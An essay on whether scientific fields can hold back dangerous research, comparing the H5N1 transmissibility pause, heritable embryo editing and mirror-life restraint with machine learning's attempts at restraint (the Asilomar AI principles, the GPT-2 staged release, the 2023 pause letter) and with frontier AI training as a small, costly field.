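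In January 2012, 40 influenza researchers, including both group leaders, announced a 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. According to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*, they wanted time to explain the benefits and safety of the research to the public, and to let governments and funders review their policies. The pause lasted just over a year, with no known breaches.

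The parent field could have supplied recruits quickly, because newcomers to H5N1 research needed less training than those in any other field that Bettencourt and colleagues modelled. But the experiments covered by the agreement needed a high-containment laboratory, which is expensive, hard to hide and usually needs government approval. Only two groups had announced results from such experiments, and the signatories included leading influenza researchers from around the world, so probably few of the people who could have done such experiments were outside the agreement.

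The pause covered experiments but not publication, the reverse of Szilard's plan. In December 2011 a US advisory board had asked journals to leave out details of the two studies. It reversed that advice the following March, and both papers were in print by June 2012, halfway through the pause. The number of people who knew how to do the work therefore probably rose during the pause.

The people who had started the pause also decided when to end it. After almost eight months, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* argued that researchers with approval from their governments and institutions should resume, because the work was essential for pandemic preparedness. On 23 January 2013 the 40 signatories declared the pause over. In a letter quoted in MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*, they explained that some countries had met the pause's aims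 and others were close to doing so. Work would restart only in countries that permitted it, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. The United States had not yet decided, which left laboratories with American grants uncertain, according to KFF's *Voluntary Moratorium On H5N1 Research Ends; Fate Of U.S.-Funded Research Unknown*.

The H5N1 pause is therefore good evidence that a small group can stop for a year, but not that it would stop permanently. The signatories always meant to resume the work, and had presented the pause as a chance to explain the benefits of the research.

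Lasting restrictions came from governments, and the American ones kept changing. In February 2013 the US health department began requiring a special review before funding certain H5N1 experiments. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The government replaced that pause with another review system in December 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for such dangerous experiments until they had a stricter policy. Like the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA, these rules act through grants, so they can't stop a laboratory funded by a private donor or another government.

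### Edited embryos and a promise nobody had made

From 2012 biologists had CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way to change a chosen stretch of DNA. If a doctor edits an embryo and starts a pregnancy with it, the child carries the change and can pass it on, so people call this heritable editing. In March 2015 a group of scientists and ethicists asked colleagues not to try it. The group included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

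That December the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington, with Baltimore chairing the organising committee. The committee said clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved questions of safety and effectiveness and until society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. Researchers could keep editing embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. The restraint was narrow and had conditions for ending it, much as Herzog and Parson recommend.

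It lasted just under three years. Around the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed to have edited the genomes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*).

He Jiankui had not broken a promise, because nobody had asked him to make one. The 2015 statement represented only the committee that wrote it. Its conditions also left readers to judge for themselves whether society had reached agreement, so an ambitious researcher could decide that it had. Some American scientists knew about his plans or the pregnancy before the announcement. A few say they tried to talk him out of it, but none of those who knew told the public.

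The barrier to entry was low. CRISPR materials are cheap, and fertility clinics already do the rest of the procedure routinely. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that about 96,000 American births in 2023 involved in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and that biotech entrepreneur Lucas Harrington has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Editing safely is much harder, because it can change some of an embryo's cells and not others, and doctors can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. This problem restrains only careful people, since others can go ahead without solving it.

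Nobody has counted the groups that could have done what He did. If there were 100, one breach in almost three years is a rate of about 0.3% per group per year. A single event can't support a precise figure, but it shows that an agreement can fail even when nearly everyone in the field follows it.

### After the breach

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) notes that China made the act itself a crime only afterwards, and the World Health Organization then began work on guidelines. The commentary concludes that ethical consensus without enforcement means little when one person decides to act quickly and alone.

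That is a fair account of 2018, but the years since have been more encouraging. No other team is known to have produced a gene-edited baby. The prison sentence may have deterred others. The harm also stayed within a few families, so other researchers still had plenty to protect by holding back. If He Jiankui had released a contagious organism, their restraint might have protected very little.

Scientists disagreed about whether to make the restraint formal. In 2019 a group that again included Berg proposed in *Nature* that countries agree not to approve any such pregnancy unless certain conditions are met. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes how this divided stem cell scientists. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, still said that nobody had established the safety or efficacy of heritable editing.

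Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked on embryo editing for six years, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone pushing it towards clinics until 2025, when several start-ups appeared at once. Cathy Tie, who founded one of them, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". Her company closed in March 2026, and she started another, Origin Genomics, to correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the new company hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

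Others in the business are less cautious. At a meeting of about 100 people near Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist and entrepreneur Max Berry suggested going abroad to implant edited embryos. He thought someone with enough money could probably do it within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to the start-up Preventive, estimated that clinical use was three to five years away. Three professional bodies estimated that it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks. The shortest estimate comes from an entrepreneur and the longest from opponents of clinical use, so it would be unwise to rely on either.

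In May 2025 the same three bodies called for a ten-year global moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists the supporting measures they want: stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who defy it, and limits on access to equipment and materials. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), in response to the start-ups' plans.

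Berg feared that company scientists would make restraint impossible, but here some companies support restraint and others oppose it. The Alliance's members include biotechnology firms, many working on gene therapies for patients already born. The three bodies warn that moving too early on embryos could damage trust in all of genetic medicine, including those therapies. A start-up that works only on embryos has no older business to protect from that loss of trust.

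The American barrier is a clause of roughly 100 words that Congress has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has to renew the clause each time, so its opponents need to block only one renewal to end it. The Broad Institute, which licenses important editing techniques, also forbids germline use in its written licences, though nonprofit institutions and government agencies don't need a written licence for internal research. Neither measure does much about a company that moves abroad, and *The Wall Street Journal* has reported that Preventive considered the United Arab Emirates.

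Few patients would lose much from waiting. Most parents can already use IVF to pick an embryo without the disease. One analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which Undark cites, found that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve couples who would almost certainly pass a disorder to every embryo. The number is larger elsewhere, with perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa who would pass on sickle cell disease. Berry instead argues from the small numbers that the only real use is enhancement, such as taller or smarter children.

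The technique is improving, but not smoothly. ISCT's list of its press coverage includes a June 2026 report headlined "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others". *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson asked for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist in Rotterdam, expects people may soon know enough to regulate heritable editing well while they still can. That would be the middle period in Collingridge's dilemma, but it would come years after the scientists' own agreement broke.

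### Mirror life, which nobody can make

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. *Mirror life* would use the opposite form of every such molecule. It doesn't exist and could not evolve from ordinary life, so somebody would have to build it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argued that mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to affect mirror bacteria, which could then spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in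 many species at once. Most of the scientists had begun as sceptics, and they describe their analysis as uncertain.

They recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a few components that would bring someone close to creating the bacteria, such as a complete mirror genome. They recommended no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, some of which may become useful drugs, and wanted most work on building ordinary cells from scratch to continue. They wanted the restrictions to hold unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

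The authors thought that the capability was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. Two of them later put it at 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) still used that range. Either progress has been slow or people are repeating one group's estimate, and the repetition shouldn't make anyone more confident in it.

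### The earliest attempt at restraint

The mirror-life authors acted before their subfield had a founding result, whereas Berg's group, the influenza researchers and the organisers of the 2015 summit acted after somebody had shown that the basic technique worked. The closest precedent is Szilard's proposal in the mid-1930s, which leading physicists dismissed. This time the people who knew most about the subject made the appeal. Some of the 38 had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves and gave up that goal. The group included scientists working in China, India and the West, a wider circle than Szilard's.

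This makes mirror life the clearest current test of the argument for starting early. Nobody has built a career or a company on a working mirror cell, and no laboratory can yet make one. If researchers can't hold back under these conditions, it is hard to see when they could, so a failure would be very informative. Two years without a mirror organism are only weak evidence that restraint works, because nobody could have built one in that time even by trying.

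The history of earlier warnings confirms that a quiet period can be mistaken for restraint. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), a set of workshop slides, quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* advising would-be makers of life to consider the danger "in detail before getting started". *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that some researchers later adopted the goal anyway, and that the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The window stayed open for 32 years after the letter because the work was so difficult, and restraint contributed little.

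The 2024 warning has had more effect. The two authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would pose no severe risks. Further meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist.

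In July 2026 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026). They argue that prevention has to succeed before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. They want the United States to work with China first, share risk assessments openly, and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country is trying to. They reject secrecy because the materials and skills are already spread around the world.

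These endorsements are less independent than they look. Matthew Nicotra helped write both the *Science* warning and the RAND strategy. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that works with the 38 authors, requested the National Academies' workshop, according to the National Academies. RAND's team started from the experts' assessment of the danger and didn't set out to test it. The warning may well be right, but much of the agreement comes from people who started with the same analysis.

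### Where researchers disagree

Hardly anyone argues in public for building a mirror organism. The synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea. The disagreement is about how much other research to restrict in order to prevent it.

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are too remote a prospect to justify stopping work on mirror molecules. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared a ban to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. At a panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Swiss foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, preferred a few clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

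Ellington's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who used transistors to commit crimes did damage that others could limit and repair, while the feared harm from mirror bacteria might be irreversible. The 38 authors also proposed something much narrower than a ban on the basic technology. Zhu's objection is harder to answer because mirror molecules have real uses, and the authors want work on them to continue. A brief from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board likewise rates the risks of mirror molecules as low.

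But the advisory board also concluded, in a passage that Ireland quotes, that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so increase the range of people who might attempt it. Parent fields could close the window this way even if nobody works on mirror bacteria. Chemists who make better mirror molecules and biologists who build better synthetic cells will lower the barrier to entry, and both have good reasons to continue. When a mirror cell becomes possible, dozens of laboratories might be a short step away from making one, as the fullerene chemists were in 1991.

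If 50 laboratories could then build one, their number never grew, and each had only a 0.1% chance per year of doing so, the agreement would have a 37% chance of lasting 20 years. Voluntary restraint is not reliable enough for a danger this large, even when each laboratory is extremely reliable. The 38 authors seem to have recognized this, because they asked for laws and possible monitoring of certain purchases as well as self-restraint. They wanted anyone who tried to build one to have to get through several difficult, expensive and slow steps. They were trying to preserve the entry barrier itself, which is more ambitious than the H5N1 pause or the 2015 statement.

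Researchers can at least keep learning while they hold back. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems respond to single mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. The results could strengthen or weaken the case for restraint without anyone building a mirror organism.

### Why did only one agreement break?

| | H5N1 transmissibility | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
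| Age when scientists asked for restraint | Months after the results became public | About three years after CRISPR's founding result | No founding result yet |
| Groups able to do the work | Two known, others probably close | No count; probably many | None |
| Entry barrier | High-containment laboratory and approvals | Low: cheap tools and a willing fertility clinic | Very high: unsolved problems and large investment |
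| Request | 60-day pause in certain experiments | No pregnancies until safe and broadly accepted | No creation of mirror organisms unless evidence rules out extraordinary danger |
| Who agreed | 40 researchers, including both group leaders | The summit's organising committee | 38 authors, then nearly 100 signatories |
| How long it held | A year, until the signatories ended it | Just under three years, until He's announcement | Two years so far |

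The embryo agreement may be less of an exception than it looks in the table. It lasted longer than the H5N1 pause, and the mirror-life agreement is still younger than the embryo agreement was when it was broken. All three were intact after one year. If the influenza researchers had asked for a lasting ban, somebody might have broken that too.

Still, some differences probably mattered. The two groups that had done the H5N1 experiments joined the pause by name, and the scientists who had hoped to build mirror bacteria helped write the warning against it. In 2015 nobody listed the people able to edit an embryo and asked each for a promise. That would have been difficult because there were so many of them, and He Jiankui might have refused or lied. But if he had refused publicly, others would at least have known whom to watch.

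The rewards were different too. The first person to produce an edited baby could expect fame, and while others held back, a scientist who wanted to be first had a reason to hurry. This is the opposite of Carlsmith's stag hunt, where a rival's restraint is a reason to hold back. Fouchier and Kawaoka already had their results when they agreed to pause, so they had less to lose. With mirror life, anyone who believes the warning has no reason to race, because a second mirror organism wouldn't protect anybody from the first.

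Kalra and colleagues think that someone might pursue mirror life because they reject the evidence of danger, or because they believe they could control the organism or use it as a weapon. Today only technical difficulty prevents such a person from succeeding. By 2018, technical difficulty no longer prevented embryo editing, and no Chinese law made the act a crime until after the twins were born. Governments have perhaps ten to thirty years to pass laws on mirror life before the same thing can happen with an organism that nobody could recall.

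## Has machine learning as a whole missed its window?

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that people write. Hundreds of thousands of people can already do it, too many for any meeting to bind, whereas nobody can yet make a mirror organism. Some people conclude that researchers missed their window for restraint. Others think there was never a usable window, because nobody knew what to restrain while the field was small. A third view is that the size of the field hardly matters, because most machine learning researchers could not build the systems that people fear.

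### How fast the field grew

The best yearly record of the field's size comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference held since 1987. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, lists the number of papers submitted each year, and a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) gives attendance figures. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives the number of submissions for 2026. The totals for all AI papers come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI).

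| Year | AI papers worldwide | NeurIPS submissions | NeurIPS attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | 1,219 | 1,354 |
| 2013 | about 102,000 | 1,420 | 1,994 |
| 2015 | – | 1,838 | 3,852 |
| 2017 | – | 3,240 | 8,008 |
| 2019 | – | 6,743 | 13,000 |
| 2021 | – | 9,122 | 17,091 (online) |
| 2023 | about 243,000 | 12,345 | 16,382 |
| 2024 | about 258,000 | 15,671 | 19,756 |
| 2025 | – | 21,575 | about 26,400 |
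| 2026 | – | 30,709 | – |

NeurIPS submissions and attendance both grew by about 22% a year, doubling every three and a half years. AI papers grew by about 9% a year and took eight years to double. The rates differ because the AI Index counts everything in computer science that its software classifies as AI, including robotics and logic, and this wider field was already large in 2013, before the recent boom. NeurIPS represents a narrower field, closer to the methods behind today's chatbots, which was still a community of about 1,400 people in 2010.

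The growth was also uneven. Like quantum computing, machine learning grew slowly for a long time before it grew quickly. NeurIPS accepted 143 papers in 1990 and 152 in 2000, although the organisers decided how many to accept, so interest may have grown more. From 2010 to 2015 submissions rose by less than 9% a year, close to the rate that Price calculated for science in general. They then rose by 39% a year until 2020, stalled for two years, and rose by 31% a year from 2022 to 2026.

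None of these series measures the number of people able to do the work. The AI Index covers only English-language publications in one database, so it leaves out work that companies don't publish. Submission totals include a prolific author many times. They also don't reflect the growth of teams. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the number of authors per accepted NeurIPS paper was about three times as high in 2024 as in 1987.

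Recent submission counts probably overstate the growth in the number of researchers. *Rejoinder* (2026), a discussion of peer review, attributes part of the increase in submissions to AI tools that speed up research. At ICLR, another large conference, the number of reviewed papers rose from 18,800 for 2026 to 40,500 for 2027, though the number of researchers can hardly have doubled in a year. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2023 would have produced only 28,900 papers.

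Attendance figures count people, but they include recruiters and online viewers and depend on the size of the venue. In 2018, submissions rose by half, but attendance rose by only 8% because tickets sold out within minutes.

Stanford HAI counts AI authors and inventors using a dataset from a company called Zeki, which identified them from their papers, data and models. In 2025 it included about 220,000 people in the United States, 50,000 in India and 49,000 in Germany. The 21 countries in the published list add up to about 520,000. The dataset leaves out China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country.

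### Too many careers

Korzekwa comes closest to saying that the window has closed, since his doubts about a research taboo on AI rest partly on the careers people have already built in the field. A taboo makes a topic disreputable, which is hard to do once universities hire people for their work on it. Elsewhere he expects companies to profit from AI more easily than anyone profited from geoengineering or nuclear power, though he doesn't mention companies when discussing the taboo. When he wrote in 2023, Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

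Journals and conferences can also no longer control what the field publishes. In 1940 Breit could hold back American fission papers by writing to a few editors. But in 2024 researchers posted about as many AI papers to open online repositories as they presented at conferences, so a paper that a conference rejects can still reach readers.

Conferences have begun to limit submissions, but only to protect their reviewers. ICLR now caps authors at 20 papers each, which would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors the year before. It also restricts authors who have never published at a major venue. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the second rule blocked 3.6% of papers, three-quarters of them led by newcomers. That rule slows the arrival of newcomers, but it selects papers by their authors' records, regardless of how dangerous the research is.

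Nobody could now restrain machine learning as a whole, but hardly anyone wants to, since most of it is harmless or useful. Someone who trains a neural network to spot crop disease would lose nothing if a few companies agreed to stop building more capable models. Most people in the field therefore have no career reason to oppose narrow restraint, though they would have one to oppose a taboo on the whole subject. In 2026, even some of the people with the most invested in AI called for a slower pace.

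### Nothing to restrain

Machine learning may also never have had a usable window. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing was already suggesting that machines might eventually take control. But nobody could say which experiments would lead to that outcome, whereas Berg's group could list two types of experiment that concerned it.

A similar list for machine learning in 2010 would have had to pick out neural networks, then one unfashionable method among many. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two graphics cards made for video games to train AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, and tested it mainly on translation. McMillan and Abelson had similarly published their neptunium result without connecting it to a bomb.

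In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improved predictably with more computation, more data and greater size. Anyone worried about more capable models could now propose a specific restraint, a limit on the computation used to train one. But as in Collingridge's dilemma, this knowledge came after the field had grown. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions that year, nearly eight times as many as in 2010.

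One objection is that "Confronting risks of mirror life" named an outcome and a few key components at least a decade before anyone could make them. Machine learning researchers might likewise have promised in 2010 not to build anything more capable than people until they knew how to control it. The promise would have required no sacrifice, because none of them could have built such a system then. But AI capabilities grow gradually and unevenly, with no threshold as clear as the creation of a mirror bacterium, so each laboratory would have had to judge for itself when the promise began to apply. The statement from the 2015 summit on embryo editing left a similar judgement to its readers, and He Jiankui judged that his own work was acceptable.

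### Counting the wrong people

These arguments may put far too much weight on the number of researchers. According to Stanford HAI, universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11%. But of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, companies made 87 on their own and universities made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the 95. The research group Epoch AI decides which models are notable, and many of them are not at the frontier, so the list is only a rough guide to who can build the most capable systems. Still, the developers on it are a very different group from the half million authors and inventors.

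Korzekwa allows that this view may be right. He expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. But he points out that a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine, while a half-built nuclear power station is unmistakable.

The number of researchers still matters for producing new ideas. A researcher with a modest computer can find and publish a cheaper way to train large models, and more organisations can then build them. An agreement among a few companies would not prevent that. Most researchers may not breach an agreement themselves, but their work can increase the number of organisations that could.

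### Two meetings that asked for little

If a field's growth closes its window for restraint, machine learning's best chances came early. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers, economists and lawyers together in Puerto Rico. They wrote an open letter, signed by thousands of people, that recommended more research on making AI safe and beneficial, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million, and the institute funded 37 research projects that summer. As one measure of the field's size, the machine learning conference NeurIPS received 1,838 submissions that year.

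In January 2017 the institute held a larger meeting, deliberately choosing Asilomar as the site. More than 100 people attended, and they adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of attendees. One principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls. NeurIPS submissions had reached 3,240, and the transformer paper appeared five months after the meeting.

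Neither meeting asked anyone to stop their current work. The principles named no experiment and set no date, so nobody could clearly breach them. This fits the view that people didn't yet know what to restrain, but doesn't prove it, because the organisers mostly wanted to make safety a respectable subject, and asking researchers to stop work would probably have driven them away. Berg's group could ask for more because it was worried about experiments that colleagues were planning that year.

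The meetings show that a lack of cohesion was not the main problem. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI company DeepMind, both took part, and nine in ten participants could agree on general principles. But shared worry did not keep the number of developers down. Warnings about AI give people a reason to enter the field if they fear that someone else will control the most powerful systems. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 partly because he feared that Google would.

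### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published a paper on the method but released only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in November.

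OpenAI called this a staged release. It restricted only its own publication, but hoped that others would adopt similar habits. The number of groups that could copy the model mattered more than the size of the field, which sent NeurIPS 6,743 submissions that year. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had copied it, none of which had released a full-sized version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after discussing it with others, including OpenAI.

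Then two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-sized copy in late August, which they had made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that, since others could do the same, releasing the model would help people study and detect machine-written text.

This is close to the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom and colleagues described. If six groups can each release a model, and each has a one-in-six chance of deciding that it should, the chance that at least one does is about 67%. Once one group releases, the others' restraint achieves little more than a delay. OpenAI had made copying easier by publishing its method, as Cohen and Boyer had with recombinant DNA.

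The danger also turned out to be smaller than OpenAI had feared. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had thought from the start that the worry was overblown, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. As with the pause of 1974, the mistake did little harm because the restraint was short and narrow, though it may have made the next warning less credible.

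OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, in 2020 without releasing the parameters. According to Stanford HAI, releasing models only through an online service has become steadily more common since then, and in 2025 it was the most common method, used for 45 of the 95 notable models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. A large field can evidently adopt restraint in publication, at least when secrecy also protects a company's profits. But other developers still release open weights (parameters that anyone can download).

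### Six months without a bigger model

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, who would use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. If the developers did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

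This request was much more definite than those of 2015 and 2017, since it specified the work to be stopped, who should stop and the minimum length of the pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as OpenAI's existing plan and criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, before the letter appeared.

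Josh Thorsteinson, who has worked on university AI safety groups and doubts that any voluntary moratorium on AI would work, wrote in an Effective Altruism Forum comment that the request "was ignored". The laboratories did ignore it, but governments acted on AI that autumn. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on its risks, and the United States ordered developers to report their largest training runs, a rule it revoked in January 2025. Neither measure was a pause, and it is hard to say how much the letter contributed to them.

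The signatories needed only a few companies to agree to the six-month pause. The size of the whole field, which produced 12,345 NeurIPS submissions in 2023, therefore does not seem to explain the failure. Suppose ten laboratories could have trained something more powerful than GPT-4, and each had the illustrative 1% yearly chance of breaching an agreement. The pause would then have had a 95% chance of lasting, compared with less than 1% if there had been 1,000 such laboratories. By this arithmetic, the number of laboratories was small enough for a pause to last, but they never agreed to one.

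The letter's main weakness was who signed it. Cohen and Boyer signed the appeal of 1974, and both leaders of the ferret experiments joined the bird flu pause. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and most of those who did weren't training a frontier model. A laboratory deciding whether to pause could learn little from the 30,000 signatures about what its rivals would do. Joliot faced the same problem in 1939, when he received the secrecy plan from people who didn't speak for Fermi.

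| | Meetings of 2015 and 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 | Pause letter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Safety research, then 23 general principles | Delay in releasing the full model | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Addressed to | The whole field | OpenAI itself, and by example others | All AI laboratories, then governments |
| NeurIPS submissions | 1,838 and 3,240 | 6,743 | 12,345 |
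| Able to do the work in question | No particular work named | More than six groups | A few companies |
| What followed | Research grants and wide endorsement | Students released a copy after six months, OpenAI the full model after nine | No leading laboratory paused |

The attempts at restraint give only weak support to the view that growth closed a window. People asked for the least when the field was smallest, so nobody knows whether researchers would have accepted a stricter request then. And between 2019 and 2023, the number of groups able to build the most capable models probably fell, even as the field nearly doubled. Two students could copy GPT-2 for $50,000, while Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. In recombinant DNA research, by contrast, a cheap method had lowered the barrier to entry.

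### Is 1975 a fair comparison?

People who think AI researchers can't do what the biologists did usually point to size and geography. Thorsteinson, for example, contrasts the molecular biologists of 1975, a small community mostly in the United States, with today's huge and scattered AI community. He adds that the biologists expected to resume their work within months, and that the incentives to build very powerful AI are far greater. The last two points seem right, and neither depends on the number of researchers.

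Comparing the size of Berg's small subfield of biology with that of all machine learning is misleading. The subfield's equivalent today is the group of people who can train frontier models. Comparing all of biology in 1975 with all of machine learning would also be fair, but nobody has ever persuaded a whole field of that size to hold back.

The community of biologists that paused was also less complete than this contrast suggests. Thorsteinson notes that the pause did not stop recombinant DNA research in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. If so, the best-known success of scientific restraint did not reach some of the people others worried about most. It still looks like a success partly because the feared accidents never happened, and a pause on AI that missed one secret programme might not turn out as well.

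The biologists' small community made the first pause easier, but much of the later restraint came from people who had never belonged to it. Issues in Science and Technology describes the biologists' self-policing as a small part of a much longer process. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a local review board met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976, and scientists from Harvard and MIT had to explain their plans to people outside the field. Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other cities held similar reviews. The eventual rules did not drive the work away, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

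Machine learning is more geographically dispersed than the field that met at Asilomar, but its most prominent work is concentrated in China and the United States. According to Stanford HAI, about 18% of AI publications in 2024 came from China and 7% from the United States, though the country was unknown for 39%. Of that year's 100 most-cited papers, 46 had American authors and 41 had Chinese authors, with some papers counted for both. The two countries also produced 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. An agreement on the most capable systems would therefore need far fewer countries than the 16 represented at Asilomar, but the two it would need most are rivals.

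## Is frontier AI training a small field again?

About ten companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, make the most capable AI models. Training such a model takes thousands of chips, so few parties would need to join an agreement on training. An agreement on research would have to include many more of the half million authors and inventors in machine learning, because a few researchers may be able to discover a better way to train a model.

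### Companies, people and chips

There is no official register of frontier developers. A reasonable list would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. A few others might belong, depending on how far behind the leaders a company can be and still count.

Researchers are harder to count, and the total depends on who is considered relevant to frontier development. Scher (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the number is plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. The frontier companies' technical staff number in the thousands. Adding every software engineer and AI chip company employee brings the total to tens of millions, but few of those people have the skills to advance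 the frontier. Even 3,000 people would be about 26 times the number who published on fission in 1939.

The cost of entering the field depends on chips. Barnett estimated that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the price of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips at about $500,000. At that price, a developer would need roughly $310 million to $3.1 billion just to buy the chips, though it could rent them for less.

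| Group | Rough size | Agreement that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies training frontier models | About ten | A limit on training |
| Technical staff at those companies | Thousands | Secrecy about a company's methods |
| Researchers relevant to the frontier | Tens of thousands | A limit on research |
| Manufacturers of the most advanced chips | A handful | Tracking of new chips |

The difference between the first and third rows matters a great deal. With the illustrative breach rate of 1% a year and no newcomers, an agreement among ten companies has a 61% chance of lasting five years. If 10,000 people know a dangerous training method, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in any year, the secret has a 37% chance of surviving the first year and less than a 1% chance of surviving five.

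### Small because it is expensive

AI research is decades old, but training frontier models is so expensive that only a few companies do it. This changes the argument for early restraint, because an entry barrier, unlike a field's youth, is something governments can preserve or even raise, for example by controlling who buys chips. They can also reconsider restraint later, as long as the barrier remains.

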